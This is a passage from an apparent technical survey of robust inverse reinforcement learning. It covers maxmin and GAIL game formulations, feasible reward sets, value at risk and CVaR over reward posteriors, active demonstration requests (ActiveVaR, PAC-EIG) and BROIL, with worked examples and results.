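The agent makes the largest feature mismatch as small as possible, and the value of the game is minus that mismatch. The best achievable score is zero, which the agent gets by matching the demonstrator's feature counts exactly. The policy with counts of (4, 2.5) guarantees a gain of 0.5 over the demonstrator when the signs of the reward weights are known. It is no longer attractive when they are unknown, because the adversary can choose weights of (−1, 0), and the policy then does worse than the demonstrator by 1.

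Feature matching is therefore the maxmin strategy for an agent that can't tell good features from bad ones. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is based on the same game, with a different limit on the weights. The adversary chooses the weights under which the demonstrator wins by the widest margin, and the agent responds with a new policy.

Syed and Schapire reach the same conclusion by giving the adversary a negated copy of every feature. Any gain on the original is then an equal loss on the copy, so the value of the game is zero. They recommend including both versions of any feature whose sign is in doubt. Even one such feature removes the guaranteed gain, because the adversary can put all the weight on it. The agent must match that feature exactly but can still do better than the demonstrator on the others.

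Brown and colleagues modified LPAL to allow weights of either sign when they compared it with BROIL. They also criticise the original method for needing an accurate estimate of the demonstrator's feature counts, which can take a very large number of demonstrations, and for letting its adversary pick a reward that completely contradicts what the demonstrator did.

### Maximum entropy IRL and GAIL as games

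Maximum entropy IRL fits the same pattern if the agent earns a bonus for entropy, H(π), and the adversary may choose weights of any size. The score is

wᵀ(μ(π) − μ_E) + H(π).

If any feature count differs from the demonstrator's, the adversary can make the agent's loss arbitrarily large, so the agent has to match them all. The bonus then selects the matching policy with the highest entropy, which is the policy that Ziebart and colleagues' method returns.

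The game also explains the weights the method learns. When actions have certain outcomes, the agent's best reply to weights w makes each path's probability proportional to exp(wᵀf), and its score is

log Z(w) − wᵀμ_E,

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(wᵀf) over all paths. This is minus the average log-probability of the demonstrated paths. The weights that hurt the agent most are therefore also the ones that make the demonstrations most probable. In the game, each weight update in Ziebart and colleagues' procedure is a move by the adversary.

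Without hand-written features, the adversary can choose a separate reward for every state and action. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe standard imitation as finding the policy whose return stays closest to the demonstrator's under every reward between 0 and 1. The adversary gives 1 to whatever the demonstrator does more often than the agent and 0 to everything else. In a task of fixed length, the resulting loss is half the sum of the absolute differences between the agent's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures, so the agent should match the demonstrator's.

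Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, applies this idea with neural networks. One network, the classifier, estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the demonstrator instead of the agent. If the demonstrator takes an action in some state three times as often as the agent, the ideal estimate is 75%. The agent earns more reward where this probability is higher, and it adjusts its policy to increase that reward. The classifier then trains again on the new behaviour.

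The classifier is the adversary because it keeps moving the reward towards whatever the agent does too rarely. When the two occupancy measures are equal, the classifier's best output is a probability of 50% everywhere, and the agent has nothing left to correct. Brown and colleagues therefore class GAIL, like LPAL, as a method that optimises for a worst-case reward, although GAIL's training objective also limits which rewards the adversary can use. *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) extends the game-theoretic view to offline, online and interactive methods, with performance bounds for each.

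### Restricting the adversary to rewards that fit

When the agent can't match the demonstrator, because it starts somewhere else or its environment has changed, an adversary free to choose the weights can pick rewards that the demonstrations rule out. In the grid of red and white cells, for example, it could penalise leaving the grid, even though the demonstrator walked straight to the exit.

The obvious remedy is to restrict the adversary to rewards consistent with the demonstrations. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018), by Jessie Huang and colleagues, looks for the policy with the best return under the worst such reward. Brown and colleagues point out that this method judges a policy by its absolute return rather than by comparison with the demonstrator.

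Lazzati and Metelli developed a more general framework in their work on partial identifiability. It takes any evidence that narrows down the reward, such as demonstrations or comparisons, and keeps the set of rewards that satisfy all of it. The user then specifies what the reward is for and how to measure the loss from a choice x if r is the true reward. The robust choice minimises the largest loss:

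min over x of max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x).

When an agent needs a policy for a new environment, x is the policy and L(r, x) is the best possible return under r minus the policy's return. If the demonstrator acts optimally, the framework adds nothing in her own environment, because copying her has zero loss under every reward in the feasible set. It becomes useful when the agent can't copy her.

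The choice is again between a short route over two red cells and a detour over six white ones, with a penalty of 1 per white cell. Here the feasible set contains two rewards, one with a penalty of 1 per red cell and the other with a penalty of 15. The table gives the loss compared with the better route.

| Policy | Loss if red costs 1 | Loss if red costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0 | 24 |
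| Detour | 4 | 0 |
| Short route one time in seven | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Always taking the detour limits the loss to 4. Taking the short route one time in seven lowers that limit to 3.4, the lowest any policy can achieve. A method that maximises the worst-case return, such as Huang and colleagues', would always take the detour, because the detour's worst return is −6 and any chance of crossing red would lower the worst case.

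Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss, 3.4 in this example, the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task. If this loss is too high, the user needs more evidence, a stronger assumption about the demonstrator or a weaker guarantee. Allowing for mistakes by the demonstrator can only enlarge the feasible set, so the uninformativeness stays the same or rises.

A single number is more useful than the test Skalse and colleagues use, which checks whether the same behaviour is best under every reward in the set. Suppose one action earns 1 under the first reward and 0.9 under the second, while another earns 0 under the first and 1 under the second. The best action depends on the reward, so the evidence fails the test. But an agent that always takes the first action loses at most 0.1, which may be acceptable.

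The drawback is that this can be hard to compute. LPAL is fast because the demonstrator's return is a linear function of the reward. The best possible return is nonlinear in the reward, since the best policy changes with the reward. Lazzati and Metelli note that this generally makes it hard to find the worst reward in a large set. The calculation is easy with a short list of candidate rewards, as in the route example.

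### A reward that fits no demonstration

Sometimes the user wants a reward instead of a policy, perhaps because the task will come later. The robust choice can then lie outside the feasible set, as Lazzati and Metelli show with an example of three actions:

| Reward | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| r′ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If a planner adopts r and r′ is true, it takes action 1 and loses 1. It also loses 1 if it adopts r′ and r is true. Planning with a reward that makes action 3 the only best action limits the loss to 0.5, so such a reward is the most useful one here, even though it is outside the set and therefore certainly false. Adding all the averages of r and r′ to the set doesn't help, because none of them makes action 3 the only best action.

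The benefit over picking an arbitrary member of the feasible set can be much larger than in this example. If the set contains every reward that makes the demonstrated policy optimal, it includes a reward of zero everywhere, and a planner using that reward could choose the worst possible policy. A reward that makes the demonstrated policy the only optimal one prevents any loss in that environment.

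### What Rob-ReL computes

No simple algorithm solves every problem in this framework. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, addresses a narrower problem, estimating how much someone prefers one policy to another, measured by the difference in return. It accepts near-optimal demonstrations and comparisons between paths or between policies.

Rob-ReL finds the largest difference M and the smallest difference m that any reward in the feasible set allows. The robust estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its worst-case error is half the width, (M − m)/2. Both searches are convex problems, so any local optimum is also a global one. Lazzati and Metelli proved that the data and steps needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that some reward satisfies all the evidence with some margin.

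In a simulated example, a person named Alice assigned values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a road. The algorithm had to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. The algorithm received one set of demonstrations, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of paths. This evidence allowed differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm chose the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. A reward chosen arbitrarily from those consistent with the evidence could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

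The range includes zero, so six pieces of evidence didn't establish even which way Alice prefers to steer. The estimate was close to the truth, but one small simulation can't show how often that would happen. The researchers also gave the algorithm exact policies and dynamics, so the experiment didn't test how well it works with limited data.

### Averaging over the set instead

In their later paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli argue for minimising the average loss over a bounded part of the feasible set, which amounts to planning with the average reward, or centroid. They consider picking an arbitrary reward too optimistic and preparing for the worst one potentially too conservative.

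If a demonstrator acts optimally and always takes the same action in the same state, the rescaled centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the action she took in each state she visited and 0 to every other action there. In states she never visited, it assigns each action a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions, because any of them could have been her choice.

The centroid is much easier to find than the maxmin policy. The learner only has to see every state on the demonstrator's usual paths once. If the demonstrator visits 20 states and reaches the rarest of them in 10% of demonstrations, about 60 sufficiently long demonstrations are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% probability. If she behaves as the learner assumes, the resulting policy is also optimal under her true reward in the environment where she gave the demonstrations.

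This simplicity makes the method less useful in states the demonstrator hasn't visited, because it gives every state its own reward and doesn't use features such as colour. In the red and white grid, it would distinguish cells the demonstrator had visited from cells she hadn't, but it would treat an unvisited white cell and a red one alike. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations don't include a maxmin policy, so they support averaging with an argument about caution, not with measured performance.

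### Is maxmin too cautious?

The main objection to maxmin is that a disastrous reward can determine the agent's choice, however improbable it is. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a red cell carries a penalty of 15. The short route then has an expected penalty of barely more than 2, compared with 6 for the detour, but an agent that maximises its worst-case return still takes the detour.

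Brown and colleagues argue that preparing for the worst possible reward is sensible for a car that sees an unknown object on the road, but not for a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. They add that even in dangerous settings, too much caution can produce nonsensical behaviour, such as a driverless car never merging onto a busy motorway.

The usual reply is that maxmin needs no prior. Lazzati and Metelli choose it for this reason, since they know only that the true reward is in the set and have no distribution over it. The reply has some force, because demonstrations that avoid the red cells can't establish that the probability of disaster is "one in a million". That figure has to come from the prior, and if the prior is a guess, so is the claim that the disaster is improbable.

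But maxmin also requires someone to guess a limit on the size of rewards. A feasible set usually has no such limit, and multiplying a reward by ten multiplies the loss by ten, so the worst case would be infinitely bad for many choices. In the route example, an agent that maximises its worst-case return crosses the red cells if the highest admissible penalty is below 3 and takes the detour if it is above 3. The demonstrations don't determine that maximum. Lazzati and Metelli raise the same problem, noting that it isn't clear what bias one choice of limits introduces compared with another.

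A designer can also restrict the adversary to rewards close to a best estimate. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, study a broad class of maxmin problems that includes this one. They typically assume that the true objective lies within a known distance of the estimate. A smaller distance makes the agent less cautious. But a reward's distance from the estimate doesn't measure how probable it is, and a designer who sets the limit by intuition is again guessing.

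Measuring the loss against the best possible return makes the agent less cautious, because the loss then includes what the agent gives up by avoiding a harmless shortcut. The agent in the table therefore crosses the red cells one time in seven instead of never. A Bayesian could also choose this policy. If the probability that red carries a penalty of 15 were one in seven, the short route and the detour would have the same expected penalty, and any mixture of them would be equally good. The maxmin calculation is therefore equivalent to assuming a chance of disaster of about 14%, a figure that depends only on the sizes of the possible losses, not on evidence about red cells.

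## Measuring risk over reward hypotheses, and asking for more demonstrations

An agent that plans with the mean reward ignores how widely its possible returns spread, and a maxmin agent ignores how improbable the worst reward is. Some risk measures from finance account for both. They can help an agent choose a cautious policy, but researchers first used them with Bayesian IRL to check existing policies and to decide which demonstration to ask for next.

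### The distribution of returns

A policy with occupancy measure u has expected return uᵀrᵢ under reward hypothesis rᵢ, and this return has the hypothesis's posterior probability, pᵢ. Evaluating a policy under 5,000 sampled rewards therefore takes 5,000 dot products and no planning. Each expected return already averages over chance events in the environment, so the spread between them comes only from uncertainty about the reward.

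Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, describe a robot that can shorten its route by crossing ground of unknown value, such as grass that might hide mud or holes. The robot has these beliefs about the ground:

| Value of crossing | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

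Their reward formula subtracts these values, but their discussion treats positive values as good, so they count as rewards here. Suppose going around the ground is worth 0. Crossing it is worth −25 − 2 + 0 + 12 + 20 = 5 on average, so an agent that maximises the average will cross.

### Value at risk

The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α. A higher α gives a more cautious measure, and α is typically 0.9 or more. Crossing has a return of at least 0 with probability 0.9 and at least 40 with probability 0.7, so its VaR at 0.9 is 0. Its VaR at 0.95 is −40.

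Going around also has a VaR of 0 at 0.9, so the two routes are equally safe by this measure, even though crossing has a 5% chance of −500. If we change −500 to −5,000, the mean for crossing falls from 5 to −220, but its VaR at 0.9 stays at 0 because VaR depends on how probable the worst cases are, not on how bad they are.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst 1−α share of the probability. At α = 0.9, half of the worst 10% has a return of −500 and the other half −40, so crossing has a CVaR of −270. At α = 0.95, its CVaR is −500. Going around has a CVaR of 0 at every level, so an agent that maximises CVaR at either of these levels goes around.

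When returns vary continuously, CVaR is simply the average of all the returns at or below the VaR. This shortcut fails when the distribution consists of separate values, as it does for a posterior made of samples. Crossing has a VaR of 0 at 0.9, but the returns at or below 0 have a total probability of 30%, not 10%. Their average is

(0.05 × (−500) + 0.05 × (−40) + 0.2 × 0) / 0.3 = −90.

The shortcut averages over three times as much probability as it should, and so makes crossing look much safer than it is.

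CVaR sometimes counts only part of a hypothesis's probability, so that it averages over exactly the worst 1 − α of the distribution. At α = 0.8, the worst 20% contains −500, −40 and half of the probability assigned to the value 0, so CVaR is −27 / 0.2 = −135. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes this as splitting the "atom" of probability at the VaR.

A formula that works for every distribution comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, who developed it for investment portfolios. For a return X, it is

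CVaR = max over σ of ( σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) ),

where (σ − X)₊ is the shortfall of X below the target σ, or zero if there is none. Raising σ by 1 adds 1 to the first term, but it also adds 1 to the shortfall wherever the return is below σ. Raising it stops being worthwhile once the probability of a shortfall reaches 1−α, and that happens at the VaR. The maximum always occurs at one of the possible returns, so it is enough to try those. For crossing at α = 0.9:

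| σ | Average shortfall | σ − 10 × average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| −500 | 0 | −500 |
| −40 | 23 | −270 |
| 0 | 27 | −270 |
| 40 | 39 | −350 |
| 50 | 45 | −400 |

CVaR is also a *coherent* measure of risk, unlike VaR. One condition for coherence is that the measured risk of a combination is never worse than the sum of the risks measured separately. Suppose that two patches of ground each have an independent 8% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise no loss. Each has a VaR of 0 at 0.9. The chance of crossing both without a loss is only 85%, so crossing both has a VaR of −100, which is worse than the sum of 0. The CVaR is −80 for each patch and about −106 for both, which is better than the sum of −160.

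### CVaR as a weaker adversary

CVaR can also take the form of a game, much like maxmin. An imaginary adversary shifts probability between the reward hypotheses to lower the policy's average return, but can't multiply the probability of any hypothesis by more than 1/(1−α):

CVaR = min over q of Σ qᵢ uᵀrᵢ, with 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/(1−α) and Σ qᵢ = 1.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives this form, called the dual, with the opposite convention for α. At α = 0.9, the adversary can raise the probabilities of −500 and −40 from 0.05 to 0.5 each. This leaves zero probability for the other values, and the average is again −270.

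| α | Largest factor | CVaR of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −38 |
| 0.8 | 5 | −135 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −270 |
| 0.95 or more | 20 or more | −500 |

α sets how far the agent moves from the mean towards the worst case. At α = 0, the adversary can't change anything, so CVaR equals the mean. At α = 0.95, the adversary can put all the probability on −500. From there on, maximising CVaR is the same as maxmin over the posterior's support, the set of hypotheses with probability above zero.

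Even when α is close to 1, the adversary can't use a reward with zero posterior probability. In practice, the support is often a list of samples from the posterior. If a disaster has a posterior probability of one in a thousand, 200 independent samples will omit it 82% of the time, and then no choice of α can make the agent prepare for it.

### Why VaR is hard to optimise

Finding the policy with the highest VaR is much harder than measuring the VaR of a given policy. With 100 equally probable hypotheses and α = 0.9, a policy's returns under its 10 worst hypotheses don't affect its VaR. The planner therefore has to choose which 10 hypotheses to ignore, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose them. For any one choice, a manageable linear programme can find the policy with the best worst-case return over the other 90. Brown and colleagues credit *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision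 Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) with the result that the general problem is NP-hard. This means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Improving a policy in small steps doesn't reliably get around this. Suppose that three rewards are equally probable and α is 2/3:

| Policy | Return under reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | VaR | CVaR |
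|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A or B at random | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

VaR has separate peaks at A and B with a dip between them, so a planner that starts near a low peak can get stuck there. CVaR has no such dips, because mixing two policies always gives at least the average of their CVaRs. BROIL, the method of Brown and colleagues, uses this property to efficiently optimise a policy's CVaR.

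### Bounding the loss of a policy

Before a hospital lets a robot lift patients, it would want to know how much worse the robot's policy might be than the best one. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate this without knowing the true reward. They measure a policy's loss relative to the best possible return under each reward. A high loss is bad, so their VaR is the loss that the policy stays at or below with probability α. The method works as follows:

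1. Sample rewards from the posterior, keeping the total size of the weights at 1 to fix the scale of the losses.
2. Compute the policy's loss under each sampled reward.
3. Sort the losses and choose one slightly above the α-quantile, to allow for having only a limited number of samples.

With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the plain estimate is the 950th smallest loss. The method uses the 961st for 95% confidence in the estimate. This correction treats the samples as independent, but samples from Markov chain Monte Carlo are not, so the real sampling error can be larger.

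Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grids of 81 cells with eight kinds of terrain. The demonstrator acted optimally, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produced the policy. The table compares the new bounds on the loss with Syed and Schapire's older bound, which uses only feature counts.

| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of grids where the bound held |
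|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| VaR at 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

With these reward weights and a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10, so the older bound gives no information in this range. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, which the VaR bound reached with one.

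Syed and Schapire's bound, however, needs no prior over rewards and no model of the demonstrator's mistakes. The VaR bound is reliable only if the posterior is, and in this test the researchers drew the true weights from the range the prior covered. When they made the demonstrator take a random action 20% of the time, the VaR bound remained accurate for β above 1 and up to 10. With β = 50, which treats the demonstrations as nearly faultless, the bound was often lower than the true loss.

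Brown and Niekum also used the bounds to rank three driving policies after a single demonstration. The demonstrator changed lanes at random but hit no cars and stayed on the road. For comparison, they computed a worst-case bound, the largest difference between each policy's feature counts and the demonstrator's.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | VaR bound at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
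| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because preferring the right lane changes the feature counts more than hitting cars does. A car is in some lane at every step but collides only occasionally. The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly because it uses the demonstrated actions, which make rewards that punish collisions more probable than rewards that punish the right lane.

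### Knowing when the demonstrations suffice

A bound on the loss can also tell a robot when to stop asking for demonstrations, but a loss of 0.94 means little to the person giving them. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put the loss on a scale from the best policy to a random one:

normalised loss = (best return − policy's return) / (best return − random policy's return).

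A value of 0 means that the policy is optimal, and 1 means that it does no better than moving at random. Changing the reward's scale doesn't affect it. The robot stops asking for demonstrations once the VaR bound on its normalised loss is below a limit set by the user, such as 0.3.

Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones in a grid, a driving simulator and two tasks with continuous states. One simpler rule stops when the policy has not changed for several demonstrations. The other sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy reproduces them. The researchers rated each rule by its F1 score, which is 1 if the rule never stops too early and never misses the point at which it could have stopped.

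In the grid and driving tasks, the risk-based rule had an F1 score close to 1 for every limit tested and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than setting some demonstrations aside. Waiting until the policy stopped changing needed somewhat fewer demonstrations in these tasks (a median difference of 12%), but its F1 score was much lower. A policy can stay the same because the last few demonstrations showed the same thing. In the continuous tasks, the risk-based rule needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative.

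The rule tolerated some bad demonstrations. The robot wrongly stopped asking for more demonstrations less than 5% of the time until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. These errors matter most because they let the robot start work with a policy that isn't good enough.

Eleven people then taught a simulated robot, with a limit of 0.3 on the normalised loss. On average, they had to demonstrate an action in 22% of the grid's states before the risk-based rule stopped the session, compared with 45% when the robot waited for its policy to stop changing and 64% when it set demonstrations aside. In the driving task, the shares were 25%, 69% and 60%. The participants also rated the risk-based rule's policies slightly higher on average, but not significantly so in statistical terms. They needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, who had picked states at random,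 and Trinh and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose more informative examples.

### Choosing which demonstration to request

A robot can also choose which demonstrations to ask for. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) introduces ActiveVaR, which computes the VaR of the policy's loss separately for each possible starting state. The robot asks the demonstrator what to do in the state with the highest VaR, updates the posterior and the policy, and repeats until every state's VaR is below a chosen limit. It can also show its own behaviour from the riskiest state and ask the demonstrator to mark the good and bad parts.

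In random grids of 64 cells with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than requesting demonstrations in random states or in states where the demonstrator's action was hardest to predict. The benefit was largest where few states were informative. In one such grid, random requests needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01. An earlier method, ARC, looks for the request that would be most informative about the reward. When the robot asked for criticism of its own behaviour, ARC learned more from each request than ActiveVaR, but it took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

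Another experiment applied the method to laying a table. The robot had to learn, for example, that a vase belongs in the centre of the table and not on top of other objects. It generated 50 arrangements of the objects, picked the one where its placement of the vase carried the most risk, and asked where the vase should go. Over 100 simulated trials, this produced smaller placement errors than asking about random arrangements.

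Trinh and colleagues combined ActiveVaR's requests for demonstrations with their stopping rule in the grid and driving tasks. The robot needed demonstrations in about 13% fewer states than when the states were chosen at random.

A weakness of ActiveVaR is that a large possible loss from one state may come from a decision the robot makes later. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with two rooms in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the first room, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second room. There, one action earns 10 and the other −10. The robot doesn't know which action is better in either room.

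With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in the first room and chooses wrongly in both rooms loses 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, while one that starts in the second room can lose only 20. ActiveVaR therefore asks about the first room. If the robot is equally likely to start in either room, its expected loss is 10.5. A reliable answer about the first room reduces this to 9.5, and one about the second reduces it to 1.

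Bajgar and colleagues propose PAC-EIG, a method that avoids this problem. It uses the loss the robot would incur from a single choice if it acted optimally afterwards. It then requests the demonstration expected to reveal the most about whether the policy's choices are right, nearly right or wrong. The goal is a policy whose loss is below ε with probability at least 1−δ under the posterior, which amounts to a limit on the VaR of the loss.

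They also proved an upper limit on the number of demonstrations that the method needs on average, the first such guarantee for active IRL with a demonstrator who makes mistakes. The limit is far too high to help in planning how many demonstrations to collect. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations.

The method needed far fewer requests in practice. In random grids of 100 cells where the robot could start in only two places, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the goal for ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 requests. ActiveVaR and the unweighted version had higher losses at that point. When the robot could start anywhere in a grid of 64 cells, ActiveVaR did about as well as the new methods. Each result is an average over 16 random grids.

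The same study shows that a plausible rule for choosing requests can fail badly. One earlier method asks for demonstrations from states where it finds the demonstrator's actions hardest to predict. The researchers tested it on a grid with a jail cell that no action could leave. Since every action in the cell was equally good, the demonstrator chose at random, and the method kept requesting demonstrations from there forever. PAC-EIG and a method that seeks information about the reward itself both learned an optimal policy within 10 requests in all 16 versions of the grid.

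The posterior also has to be accurate enough to show where the reward is uncertain. In their later work on QVIRL, Bajgar and colleagues let three Bayesian methods request up to 30 five-step demonstrations in small grids. All three chose requests using the rule that seeks information about the reward. QVIRL learned almost as well as ValueWalk, the slower sampling method used as the reference. AVRIL, whose posterior is too narrow, stopped improving after about 10 requests.

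Another test of QVIRL used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing in which sampling methods are too slow. The learner began with one full demonstration. It then chose starting points from 100 candidate states and received a 10-step demonstration from each one it chose. Over 10 runs, ActiveVaR and choosing states to gain information about the reward both did substantially better than choosing at random. All the candidates came from the demonstrator's own flights, so the test didn't cover requests from situations she had never been in.

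### When asking beats hedging

Asking for a demonstration is valuable if the answer could change what the agent does. Suppose the robot at the edge of the unknown ground can ask a demonstrator to show what she would do there. If she rarely makes mistakes, she crosses when the ground has a positive value and goes around when it has a negative one. By copying her, the robot gains 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 = 32 on average and avoids both bad cases. Without asking, it can cross for an average of 5 or hedge by going around for 0. Asking is therefore better than crossing if it reduces the robot's reward by less than 27, and better than going around if it reduces it by less than 32.

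Her choice doesn't show whether the penalty for bad ground is 40 or 500, but the robot no longer needs that information. Requesting a demonstration from the right place is therefore much more useful than getting another one of the usual route.

Asking has no value if the same policy is best under every plausible reward, however uncertain the reward is. It also does little good if the demonstrator can't judge the situation better than the agent can, or if her answer is so unreliable that it barely changes the posterior. Sometimes nobody can answer in time, so the agent has to act on its current posterior.

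## Bayesian robust optimisation: balancing the average and the bad cases

An agent that has to act on its current posterior can use CVaR to choose a policy as well as to check one. BROIL, the method of Brown and colleagues, looks for the policy π that maximises

λ × E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[ψ(π, R)],

where R is the unknown reward and ψ is a measure of performance. Here ψ is the policy's return, although BROIL can also measure performance relative to the demonstrator. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, BROIL ignores risk and gives the same policy as planning with the mean reward. At λ = 0, it considers only CVaR. The level α separately sets how large a share of the probability counts as the bad cases.

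Javed and colleagues' example of the robot at the edge of the unknown ground shows how the two settings interact. Crossing has a mean return of 5, and its CVaR is −270 at α = 0.9 and −500 at α = 0.95. If we assume that going around has a return of −20 under every reward hypothesis, BROIL gives each route the score shown in the table.

| λ | Crossing, α = 0.9 | Crossing, α = 0.95 | Going around |
|---|---|---|---|
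| 1 | 5 | 5 | −20 |
| 0.95 | −8.75 | −20.25 | −20 |
| 0.9 | −22.5 | −45.5 | −20 |
| 0.5 | −132.5 | −247.5 | −20 |
| 0 | −270 | −500 | −20 |

At α = 0.95, crossing wins if 5λ − 500(1 − λ) is greater than −20, which requires a λ above about 0.95. At α = 0.9, it requires a λ above about 0.91. A λ of 0.9 puts 90% of the weight on the mean but still sends the robot around at either level, because the two routes differ by only 25 in their means but by 480 or 250 in their CVaRs. A user therefore can't choose λ sensibly without knowing the sizes of the returns. One solution is to compute the best policy for many values of λ and plot the mean against the CVaR, as Brown and colleagues do in their experiments.

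### The case for combining the two

BROIL is motivated by the fact that several rewards usually fit the same demonstrations. It can use probabilities for these rewards from any source, including Bayesian IRL, experience with earlier tasks, and a hand-written reward that the agent treats only as evidence of what the designer wanted.

The next premise is that a policy that is best under one of these rewards can do very badly under another. Whether this holds depends on the task. If the same policy is nearly best under every plausible reward, BROIL has nothing to trade off and any λ gives about the same result. Crossing the unknown ground, by contrast, is the best choice under most hypotheses, but under one hypothesis it loses 480 compared with the detour.

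Worst-case planning would avoid a large loss however improbable it was, while BROIL takes the probability into account. At α = 0.9, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million and a return of −500 instead of 0 can lower the CVaR by at most 0.005.

All this helps only if the posterior is informative enough to weigh the hypotheses against each other, which is the most doubtful premise. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) offers some evidence from Atari games. Brown used Bayesian REX to infer posteriors from ranked demonstrations, then computed the mean and VaR of several policies' returns. One policy came from an agent partly trained on the true game score. Another did nothing, which in some games lets the player survive for a very long time. A learned reward that gives a small positive reward at every step can make this policy look excellent.

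| Game and policy | Predicted mean | VaR at 0.95 | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the MAP reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Seaquest, partly trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest, does nothing | 2,472 | 843 | 0 |

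In Beam Rider, an agent that compared only means would choose to do nothing, but the VaR shows that doing nothing is very risky. In Breakout, the VaR also ranks the idle policy below the partly trained one, but it ranks the best player last. Brown suggests this is because the best demonstration scored only 32 points. None of the demonstrations reached the upper layers of bricks, so hitting them could still be bad under the posterior.

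In Seaquest, doing nothing scored far higher than playing on both the mean and the VaR. Adding one ranked demonstration of idle play corrected this, lowering the idle policy's mean to −322 and its VaR to −578. In Enduro and Space Invaders, both measures already ranked the idle policy last. The posterior was therefore useful in most of these games, but its tail did not reliably reveal a bad policy and sometimes made a good one look bad.

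### The objection from expected utility

Even with a perfect posterior, it isn't obvious that an agent should be averse to risk over rewards. In expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, each outcome has a number that already reflects how much the decision-maker cares about it. Someone who fears losing the robot should give that outcome a very low number and then maximise the average. If −500 already measures how bad the loss is, the extra weight BROIL puts on bad cases counts that badness twice.

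With λ = 0.9 and α = 0.9, the robot cautiously takes the detour, which earns 25 units less reward on average than crossing. If 1,000 robots each faced a separate piece of ground with these odds, sending them all around would lose about 25,000 units compared with letting them cross.

Caution of this kind can also lead an agent to avoid free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, make this criticism of a broad class of theories that treat aversion to unknown probabilities as rational. They argue that such theories permit behaviour most economists would call irrational, including sensitivity to costs that nobody can recover. CVaR is open to the same objection about information, as a small example shows:

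| Reward hypothesis | Probability | Return from crossing | Return from the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | −100 | −15 |
| B | 48% | 10 | −15 |
| C | 50% | 10 | −15 |

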